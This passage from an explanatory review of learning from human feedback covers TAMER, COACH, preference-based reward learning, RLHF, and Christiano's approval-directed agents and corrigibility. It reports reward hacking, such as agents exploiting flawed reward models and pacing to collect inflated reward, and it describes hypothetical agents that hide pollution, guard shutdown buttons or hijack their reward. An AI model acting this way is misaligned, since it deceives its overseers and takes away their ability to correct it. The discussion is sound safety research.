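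Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, and COACH handled the other kinds best. The comparison may be a little unfair to TAMER. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, the tested version adds a fraction of each signal to its estimate, whereas Knox and Stone's agent moves its estimate towards the signal. The test also used exact advantages, which no human trainer could supply because the program calculated them from the learner's internal probabilities.

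The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, which could drive forward or backward, turn either way or stay still. Its trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller and could not see how the program processed the camera image. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time needed to check it:

- approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
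- back away from a near ball and turn away from a far one;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- drive to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in parts. For the back-and-forth task, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once close, then did the same with the cylinder. For the drive to the cylinder, the trainer borrowed lure training, teaching the robot to follow the ball, using the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarding the whole trip with a single +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder with no ball in sight.

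TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. Lure training failed because TAMER provides no way to reward a long sequence. This second failure is weak evidence about whether feedback is relative to current behaviour, because the long trace is a separate feature that a designer could, in principle, add to another algorithm.

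The study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with a fast control loop and a noisy camera. But the evidence is qualitative, and the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used the fading and graded rewards that COACH handles well. The study therefore doesn't establish whether an ordinary owner would get the same results or find COACH easier to train than TAMER.

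### How praise can make TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to TAMER's attempt to match the size of each signal, and built a case to show this. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by rewarding it with many rapid presses, which TAMER adds up into one large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

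To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that with both objects in view a TAMER agent predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. The agent stays, and the trainer presses +1 to confirm the behaviour. If the agent moves its estimate 30 per cent of the way towards the new signal, the prediction for staying falls from 5 to 3.8, and moving forward becomes the top-rated action. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action it follows more likely.

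Relative feedback does not always make TAMER fail. In each row of the table of advantages, the best action has the highest number, so an agent that learned any single row would choose correctly. TAMER can fail when its estimates come from different rows. For example, a learner that earned +5 for the middle action early on may keep that estimate long after it stops taking the action, while its estimate for the best action falls below +5 as praise for that action fades.

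### What COACH needs from the trainer

TAMER and COACH both require trainers to foresee an action's consequences, but COACH also requires them to know what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that giving the exact advantage would require trainers to "peer inside" the learner. In practice, trainers have to estimate the learner's policy by watching it. This is easy with a dog that has taken the same route twice, but much harder with an agent that has rarely or never visited most of its thousands of states.

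*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analysed three kinds of feedback that people may give: the task's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. It found that the original COACH should converge properly with the advantage but can settle on a poor policy with the other two, because it has no discount factor and so weights distant rewards as heavily as immediate ones. In the paper's example, one route gives a reward of 10 at once and another gives 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of γ, the second route is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH chooses it whatever γ is.

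Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began, and lets the trace last for the whole run. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, assuming the trainer is perfectly consistent. In simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER failed with immediate rewards and struggled with advantages.

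The proof for right-or-wrong feedback has a gap for tasks that end, because it assumes the agent can keep receiving 1s forever. In the corridor, with γ at 0.9, walking straight from the left cell again receives 1.9, but a robot that steps right and back left forever receives 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. An agent that adds up this feedback therefore does better by never arriving. In the 2017 comparison, Q-learning had the same problem when correct moves were praised, while COACH avoided it because it ran without an eligibility trace and so credited each signal only to the action that prompted it.

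### Feedback as evidence about the right policy

Two earlier methods assume the trainer has a correct policy in mind and treat each feedback signal as evidence of what that policy is, rather than as a reward or a measurement of an action's quality.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), describe an algorithm called Advise for agents that learn from the environment's reward and a human's comments together. The human labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with a probability C, which the designer has to estimate. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

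C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 80 per cent and two give about 94. With C at 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 50 per cent however many there are. A refinement of the formula assumes that each state has only one optimal action, so praise for one action also counts against the others. The agent then multiplies the resulting probabilities by those it has learned from the environment's reward. Unlike Knox and Stone's combinations, this method doesn't require deciding how many points a "right" is worth.

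Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by its gain in total reward over a reinforcement learner without human help, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best rival, the method Knox and Stone had found most effective, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the trainer labelled half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise still did better than the rival in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Cederborg and colleagues later validated the approach with human trainers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on it.

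Several of COACH's developers had previously worked on SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats praise, criticism and silence as messages whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. Suppose a trainer criticises nine mistakes in ten but praises only one correct action in ten, and never praises a mistake or criticises a correct action. She is then silent after 90 per cent of correct actions and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. If the agent thought an action equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence should raise its confidence that the action was right to 90 per cent. With a trainer who praises often and rarely criticises, silence would suggest that the action was wrong. SABL can learn how often a trainer gives each kind of signal, whereas TAMER and COACH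 learn nothing from silence.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues found in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015) that people give feedback in many different ways. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers could change what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it.

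Neither SABL nor Advise allows for a trainer whose standard changes with the learner's behaviour. If a trainer praises the middle of our three actions three times while the learner is poor, then punishes it once after the learner improves, Δ is 2. Advise would be about 94 per cent confident that the middle action is optimal, though the trainer never thought so. It would treat one of her signals as an error even though she had been consistent. Enough further punishment would correct the estimate, but the agent would have wasted time unlearning what her earlier praise taught it.

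The dog study supports COACH on this point, at least in one simple task. However, COACH does not learn an individual trainer's habits, which the evidence on silence suggests would be useful. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) combines the two ideas in a version of SABL where the chance of praise or criticism depends on the advantage of the agent's latest action.

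### Deep COACH, and another method called COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a deep neural network that learns from screen images in Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH starts with a network already trained to compress images, and it reuses stored feedback. Each stored item is a short stretch of behaviour ending in a signal from the trainer. Deep COACH also keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few signals are enough to change what the agent does and the trainer can see their effect.

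Two of the authors trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. A reward for patrolling is awkward to write down, because an agent that earned points at each corner could stand in one corner and collect them. Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER learned to reach the block about as reliably, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, which the theory of relative feedback predicts, but they knew the theory. The comparison also rests on five runs of one task and three of the other, so it mainly shows that the method can work with expert trainers.

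The name COACH can be confusing because Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar had already used it in 2015 for a different method, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Celemin and Ruiz del Solar (2019) describe it as a way to advise agents with continuous actions, such as setting a speed or a steering angle. The person signals "more" or "less", and the agent adjusts the size of its action, using past corrections to decide by how much. The person tells the agent how to change its action, rather than only how good it was, as in evaluative feedback. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) also used the name Deep COACH, or D-COACH, for a deep version of the corrective method in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*.

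## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

TAMER and COACH treat a trainer's signal as an evaluation of an action. Other research treats a person's judgements as evidence about a reward function that she has in mind but cannot write down. The agent infers this function and then tries to maximize the inferred reward over the long run.

Suppose a person watches two short clips of the robot in the corridor and prefers the one where it reaches the door to the one where it bumps the wall. The agent infers that reaching the door probably carries some reward. It can then use Q-learning or a similar method to work out that stepping right from the left cell is worthwhile because it leads towards the door. The person never has to rate that step or even know that it helps, so she needs much less foresight than a TAMER or COACH trainer. However, the agent has to solve the credit assignment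 problem again, and it will optimize the inferred reward function even where that function is wrong.

Most of this research uses human comparisons because people find it hard to give numerical scores consistently. In a medical problem, for example, someone would have to decide how many points to subtract for a patient's death, and that fairly arbitrary choice would affect which treatment the agent chooses. A doctor can more easily say which of two outcomes is better.

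### Ranking a robot's attempts

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots. Nobody knows what reward an individual robot should receive when the goal concerns the whole swarm, and a person cannot demonstrate the task by taking a robot's place. But an expert can watch two attempts and say which was better.

In this method, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program then fits a scoring function to the rankings. The score is a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in different combinations of sensor readings and motor commands. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with this function, and shows the expert the most promising one, with some preference for behaviour she has not seen.

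In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when it had no scoring function to filter out poor candidates before the expert saw them. On a task where two robots had to explore together, the method was about ten times faster. Akrour and colleagues also tried to predict the rankings from the weights of the robot's neural network controller. This gave no speed-up in the maze, probably because a small change in the weights can produce completely different behaviour. A fixed rule stood in for the expert in these tests, so the results show how few rankings the method needs when the expert's answers are reliable.

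Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues also combined preference learning with reinforcement learning in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, presented at the same 2011 conference. Their program ranked the actions available in each state by trying each one and then following the current policy to the end, without asking a person.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions further by choosing more carefully which attempts to show the expert. Many scoring functions fit a handful of rankings equally well. The expert compares each new attempt with the best so far, so APRIL takes the score of the better of the two under each function and looks for the new attempt that makes the average of these scores highest. It was tested on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the agent sets a drug dose that must shrink a tumour without making the patient too ill.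 A program again played the expert. After 15 rankings, each supplying only one bit of information, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and had received an expert's demonstration at the start.

Watching entire attempts at a task takes time, so Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked an expert to compare pairs of short clips. Both clips began in the same state and usually lasted 10 or 20 steps, whereas a full Mountain Car attempt could last 1,000. They assumed the expert had a target policy in mind and would prefer whichever clip was closer to what that policy would have done. Each answer is therefore evidence about the right policy, as in Advise, rather than about a reward. The program kept a sample of plausible policies and asked the question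 expected to most change its estimate of which policy was right. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 500 random ones, but choosing questions made little difference when the agent had to balance a bicycle or swing a two-link robot into a handstand. The expert was simulated and compared clips exactly as the model assumed, so these results cannot show whether people compare clips that way.

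People also make mistakes when comparing options, especially when neither is much good or both are nearly right. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) modelled these mistakes in *Programming by Feedback*. They assumed that a user always answers correctly when the difference in value exceeds some threshold, and that below it her chance of being right falls steadily to one half as the options become equal. At half the threshold, she is right 75 per cent of the time. The program treats the threshold as unknown and lets it vary, because otherwise one unusually bad mistake could permanently rule out the correct scoring function. They report that a handful of interactions were enough to solve small benchmark problems in simulation and to program a Nao, a humanoid robot.

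### From a few rankings to deep reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to much harder problems, controlling simulated robots with many joints and playing Atari games from the screen image. Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents three years earlier, and the paper cites concerns about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values.

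Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch. COACH learns only while its trainer gives feedback, so using it for deep reinforcement learning would take too much of the trainer's time. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model on a small number of human comparisons and used it to compute a reward for every step. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

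Three processes run at the same time:

1. **Acting.** The agent acts in its environment, receives a reward from the model at each step, and uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to increase its return.
2. **Asking.** The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. She chooses the better one, calls it a tie, or says she cannot tell.
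3. **Fitting.** The program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts her answers better. It discards pairs she could not judge.

As the agent improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour for people to compare. Their answers correct the reward model, which changes what the agent learns. These processes can run in parallel.

### From a choice to a reward

The model never receives a number from the person. It has to find rewards that would explain her choices. Write r̂(s,a) for the reward the model predicts for action a in state s, and let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these predictions over the two clips. The probability that she prefers clip 1 is assumed to be

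P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings follow the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. Only the difference between the sums matters, since dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

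P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

If the sums are equal, P is 0.5. If clip 1's sum is larger by 1, P is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives more than 0.99.

The fitting process penalises the model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If clip 1 leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if she chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if she chooses clip 2. Each choice therefore pushes the predicted rewards up in the clip she chose and down in the other, more strongly when the model gave her choice a low probability. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

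The formula gives a mistake almost no probability when one clip has a large lead, but a tired rater can press the wrong key even on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × P + 0.05. A lead of 1 now gives 0.71, and no lead can give more than 0.95. If clip 1 leads by 10 and the rater chooses clip 2, the penalty is about 3 instead of about 10, so one slip distorts the model much less. *Programming by Feedback* instead assumes that the user makes no mistakes once the difference is large enough.

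In most experiments, an ensemble of three networks predicted the reward. Each network was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the program averaged their rescaled predictions. To choose which comparisons to request, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked a person about the pairs for which the networks' predictions differed most, in the hope that those answers would be the most informative.

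### What 700 or 5,500 comparisons taught

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. They blanked out the score in the Atari games. Many tasks also restart when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent could learn from the restart alone that something had gone wrong, so they never signaled to the agent that an episode had ended.

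Most raters were contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They usually answered in 3 to 5 seconds, so a task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The paper compares their answers with simulated answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as an agent that received the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they performed slightly better than that agent. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a task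 with a four-legged robot called Ant. Human feedback worked better than simulated feedback on that task, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. The agents learned from 5,500 human comparisons, or from various numbers of simulated ones:

| Game | Result, compared with learning from the true reward |
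|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest | Eventually came near it with simulated comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Eventually came near it with simulated comparisons; failed to beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially with simulated comparisons but never matched it |
| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons |

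On most games, human comparisons did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated comparisons. They worked badly on Qbert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives any reward. The raters favoured clips where the car was only getting closer to overtaking, as well as those where it overtook, so the agent had something to learn from much earlier.

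These results are good evidence that a small number of comparisons can replace a reward function. They are weaker evidence about how human and simulated feedback differ, because each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. One of the paper's authors did the rating for two of the robotics tasks.

The method is most useful for tasks that have no existing reward function. Christiano and colleagues trained the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The team gave this feedback themselves and judged the results from videos. Video can mislead evaluators, as happened at OpenAI when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an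 object.

The cost of human feedback was comparable to that of computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for an Atari agent cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since the cost of computing would remain.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed or replaced them one at a time, using simulated comparisons. The clearest result was that agents did badly when the team collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model with new ones. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

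An untrained Pong player mostly loses points, so comparisons of its play teach the reward model that losing is bad but provide little information about winning. As the agent improves, it reaches situations missing from the data and relies on predictions that nobody has checked. A bad prediction would do little harm if the agent rarely encountered it, but reinforcement learning favours behaviour with high predicted reward, so the agent tends to find behaviour that the model overrates. Regular new comparisons let people correct these errors. In the full method, about a quarter of the robotics comparisons came from the untrained agent, and the rest were collected during training at a falling rate.

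Clips also worked much better than single frames, which would have needed many more comparisons to get the same robotics results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters need some time to understand even a very short clip, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

Selecting questions by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random, even though Wilson and colleagues had found that it cut the number of questions needed in Mountain Car tenfold. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty crude. Networks may disagree about a pair because the clips are strange or confusing, and the answer may then not help the agent much.

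The team also trained the model to predict the exact total reward of each clip instead of which clip was better. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. This experiment used perfect scores from a program, so it probably understates how useful comparisons are when people give the feedback. Human raters found it much easier to compare robotics clips consistently than to score them.

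### Why the agent looks ahead

The reward model resembles TAMER's Ĥ(s,a). Christiano and colleagues mention that TAMER differs from their work in learning from ratings, having a trainer watch the agent as it acts, and tackling tasks that are much quicker to learn. TAMER also uses its predictions myopically, whereas the 2017 agents maximise a discounted sum of predicted rewards, with γ at 0.99 in the Atari games and 0.995 on the robotics tasks.

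With γ at 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, or a little under five seconds of play. On the robotics tasks, this takes 138 steps, or about 3 to 14 seconds depending on the robot. These horizons are short by human standards but long enough for an agent to accept a low reward now to reach a better position.

In keeping with this design, raters were instructed to "select the one in which better things happen", to judge only what they saw in the clip, and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. A clip of a submarine that has just hit a fish but is about to run out of air should therefore win the comparison, because the agent's own learning will account for the air. A TAMER trainer, by contrast, should punish the same submarine for failing to surface.

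COACH differs even more from learning from comparisons, because a rater who compares two clips does not need to know what the agent usually does, and her standard should not rise as the agent improves. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, much as TAMER lets recent feedback replace old feedback. But Christiano and colleagues did this because the agent's behaviour changes over time, and they assumed the underlying reward stayed the same.

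An agent that looks ahead can find strategies its raters would never think of and account for consequences they cannot see in a two-second clip. It can also put together a long sequence of steps that the reward model mistakenly rates highly, as in the endless Pong rallies.

### Do comparisons express reward or regret?

If people judge a clip partly by where it leaves the agent, its summed reward does not correctly explain their choices. Bradley Knox, who had developed TAMER with Stone, and his colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people prefer the clip with less *regret*. Regret measures how much worse the agent's behaviour was than the best it could have done from the same starting point.

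Suppose a robot in a longer corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the door, with no discounting. It starts 5 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the Bradley–Terry formula used in 2017 gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. But the robot needs 3 more steps after the first clip and 7 after the second. Its best possible total was −5 at the start, and is now −5 after the first clip and −9 after the second, so the clips have regrets of 0 and 4. If regret replaces summed reward in the formula, the first clip has about a 98 per cent chance of being chosen, which seems much closer to what a person would do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by Knox and colleagues, uses a similar pair, in which both clips sum to −2 and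 one has a regret of 4.

Regret is closely related to advantage. In the example, each step towards the door has an advantage of 0 over the best available behaviour, and each step away has an advantage of −2. A clip's regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign changed. This *optimal advantage* compares an action with the best policy, whereas COACH's trainers compare it with the agent's current policy. Optimal advantage therefore does not change as the agent learns, and it is never above 0.

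Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, and that reward functions learned with the regret model led to better performance. They left tests with deep neural networks for later work, so the result does not show that the 2017 agents would have done better with the regret model. The 2017 instructions also told raters to judge only what happened in the clip, which may have brought their judgements closer to the summed-reward model. Even so, the Enduro raters gave credit for getting closer to a car before overtaking it, which helped the agent learn. This looks more like a judgement about the agent's situation at the end of the clip.

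If comparisons do express regret, a program that fits summed reward to them will learn something close to the optimal advantage and treat it as reward. This often does little harm. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent gets the highest total by always taking the best action. However, adding the same constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't show whether the learned reward includes such a constant. Suppose the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step in the long corridor. A step towards the door now earns 2 and a step away earns 0. A robot that paces back and forth collects 2 points every other step indefinitely, so it does better by never reaching the door. A myopic robot would still walk straight there, because 2 is more than 0.

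The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because their agents never received a signal that an episode had ended. In a task without an end, adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. For tasks that do end, the regret model gives a reason to return to TAMER's rule of taking the action with the highest prediction.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also applies this interpretation to language models. Developers ask people to compare replies to the same message, fit a reward model to the answers, and train the language model to write replies that score highly. They usually treat each reply as a complete task, even when it is one turn in a longer conversation. If the score is a reward, this ignores how the reply affects later turns. If it is an optimal advantage, the rater has already considered those effects, and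 the language model can aim for the highest score. The second interpretation makes better sense of the practice, but like TAMER, it requires people to foresee consequences, and a rater comparing two pieces of advice may have little idea what would happen if someone followed either one.

### The path to language models

Researchers applied the method to language models within about two years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used human comparisons to train a model to continue text in a particular style and to summarise articles. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) concentrated on summaries and produced some that raters preferred to ones written by people. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method to the wide range of requests that users send to a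 general-purpose assistant. Raters preferred the answers of its tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. All three teams also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the reward model. Later in 2022, OpenAI used much the same procedure to train ChatGPT.

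## Approval-directed agents in AI safety writing

Agents trained from human comparisons still pursue a reward, although they have to infer it. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano asked whether a far more capable machine could work without such an objective by taking the actions a person would approve of. The essay relies on arguments and thought experiments because such machines did not exist. He developed the case in *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), and *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a design that someone could program.

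### Agents that resist correction

Many AI safety researchers expected advanced AI to be *goal-directed*, choosing its actions to bring about some outcome, and worried about what would happen if its designers got the goal slightly wrong. Suppose a capable agent runs a factory, and its goal counts output but leaves out pollution. If the owners notice the pollution, they will change the goal, and the agent will then make fewer goods, which is a worse outcome by its current goal. An agent that foresees this has a reason to hide the pollution or keep the owners away from its code, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

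Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite an incentive to resist. They looked for a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button. This is difficult because the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button if shutting down scores worse than carrying on, and a reason to get the button pressed if shutting down scores better.

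Christiano contrasts approval-directed agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward maximiser. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but it shows where perfect reward maximisation leads. If a person supplies the reward by pressing a button, AIXI does best by taking control of the button. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which borrows from AIXI's design, calls this AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

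### The rule

Christiano calls his agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. If V(a) stands for the rating Hugh would give action a after reflection, Arthur picks the action that maximises

E[V(a)]

where E means the average over all the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give, weighted by how likely each one is.

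The rating is hypothetical. In the version for a system that can answer questions in plain English, Arthur estimates how good Hugh would judge an action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. If Arthur handled Hugh's letters, for example, it might send two hundred in a morning, choosing each reply by the rating it estimates Hugh would give after a few hours' thought, without consulting him.

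The hypothetical Hugh may also use powerful computers, employ assistants, take a very long time, look back with hindsight, or even consult Arthur. In a discussion of Christiano's *Recent AI safety work*, one reader took an approval-directed agent to be a near-perfect simulation of a person. Christiano replied that the agent doesn't have to simulate Hugh, just as a goal-directed agent doesn't have to simulate the universe. Both make the best predictions they can, so designers can build crude versions of either.

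When Hugh rates actions, nobody has to write down his goals, and Arthur has no fixed goal of its own to defend against him. Rating actions may still seem only to hide the goal, because Hugh approves of an action for what it will achieve. He cannot judge a request to move a robot's foot six inches to the left, for example, until he knows what the movement is for. Christiano accepts that Hugh has to think about his goals and that Arthur has to predict the result of an action.

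### Can the agent outperform its overseer?

Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the human overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good and would lose to a program that chooses moves by how good they actually are. Giving Hugh more hours to think would improve his chess only to a limited extent.

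Christiano answers that Hugh can rate much smaller decisions. He can judge each choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than the final move, and could hypothetically spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. Billions of sensible small choices could add up to a much stronger player than Hugh. Ordinary chess programs give this some support, since their programmers wrote search rules they understood and produced programs they could not beat. It is less clear that other kinds of work, such as running a company, break down into small steps that a person can judge one at a time.

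In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano returned to the objection that approval-directed decisions are never better than the overseer's judgement. He argued that inferring a person's goals and seeking their approval are "complements rather than substitutes". Hugh could, for instance, use a program that infers goals to help him rate. Usefulness was still one of Christiano's three main concerns. He did not know whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one unless its overseer was extremely powerful, though he was "cautiously optimistic".

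### Why judge actions instead of outcomes?

A goal-directed agent needs a score for outcomes. If the agent is powerful enough to shape the distant future, someone has to be able to compare whole futures, some of which would last billions of years and be deeply unfamiliar to us. Christiano thinks we could do this properly only after learning more than humanity now knows and becoming radically different and wiser people. By contrast, he thinks an overseer needs to know only what the agent knows to rate its actions well enough to guide it.

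He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose long enough reflection would reveal that the diamond is in box B, but the evidence Arthur has time to consider makes box A 70 per cent likely. If Hugh considers the same evidence for at least as long as Arthur does, his rating will be at least as good a guide as Arthur's guess. Arthur therefore does no worse by predicting Hugh's judgement than by predicting the diamond's location, and Hugh never has to find out where the diamond is.

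This assumes Hugh can learn everything relevant that Arthur knows. That is easy with two boxes, but much harder if Arthur has read a million medical papers and recommends a drug because of a pattern across all of them. Christiano considers this one of the key open questions for his approach.

### Avoiding lock-in

Designers of a goal-directed agent must decide in advance what its goal is, what it assumes before it has any evidence, how it treats tiny probabilities and infinite quantities, and which theory of rational choice it follows. If they choose badly, a sophisticated agent may never correct the mistake on its own, and correcting it from outside may take a lot of work.

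An approval-directed agent requires far fewer design decisions in advance. When something unforeseen happens, it does what its overseer would approve of in that situation. It can also look for flaws in its own design and change its way of reasoning, or even its overseer, if the current overseer would approve.

The same reasoning applies to corrigibility. If Hugh has firmly told Arthur to switch itself off and would rate switching off more highly than continuing to run, Arthur switches off, even if it believes it could serve him better by staying on. Arthur does not need a carefully balanced score for being on or off, because it values neither state except through Hugh's rating. Christiano also discusses an extreme case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, in which an agent considers taking its user's brain apart to learn what he wants. Even a mediocre predictor can tell that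 the user would disapprove.

The argument assumes that Hugh's values stay steady as he learns more and that he recognises real improvements. If he would approve of a bad, permanent change, Arthur will make it. Christiano worries that long reflection could change Hugh's priorities, perhaps leaving him less interested in the real world or convinced that he lives in a simulation. He therefore prefers to define approval as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. He also admits that the account of corrigibility is incomplete. Arthur behaves cautiously only because Hugh would want it to, which does not explain how a reasoner could recognise that its own reasoning might be wrong.

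### Failing gracefully

Christiano argues that small mistakes in specifying approval would probably make an agent disappointing rather than hostile. Suppose Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and judges proposals superficially. Arthur, the agent, would then do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had also approved of actions that hid the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to conceal the error.

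This requires even a slightly wrong measure of approval to give low ratings to deception and serious harm. Christiano thinks even a weak predictor could learn that Hugh disapproves of actions that take control away from him. If Arthur misunderstood Hugh more generally, Christiano expects Arthur would be inert. Hugh could also approve of Arthur asking him whenever it was unsure.

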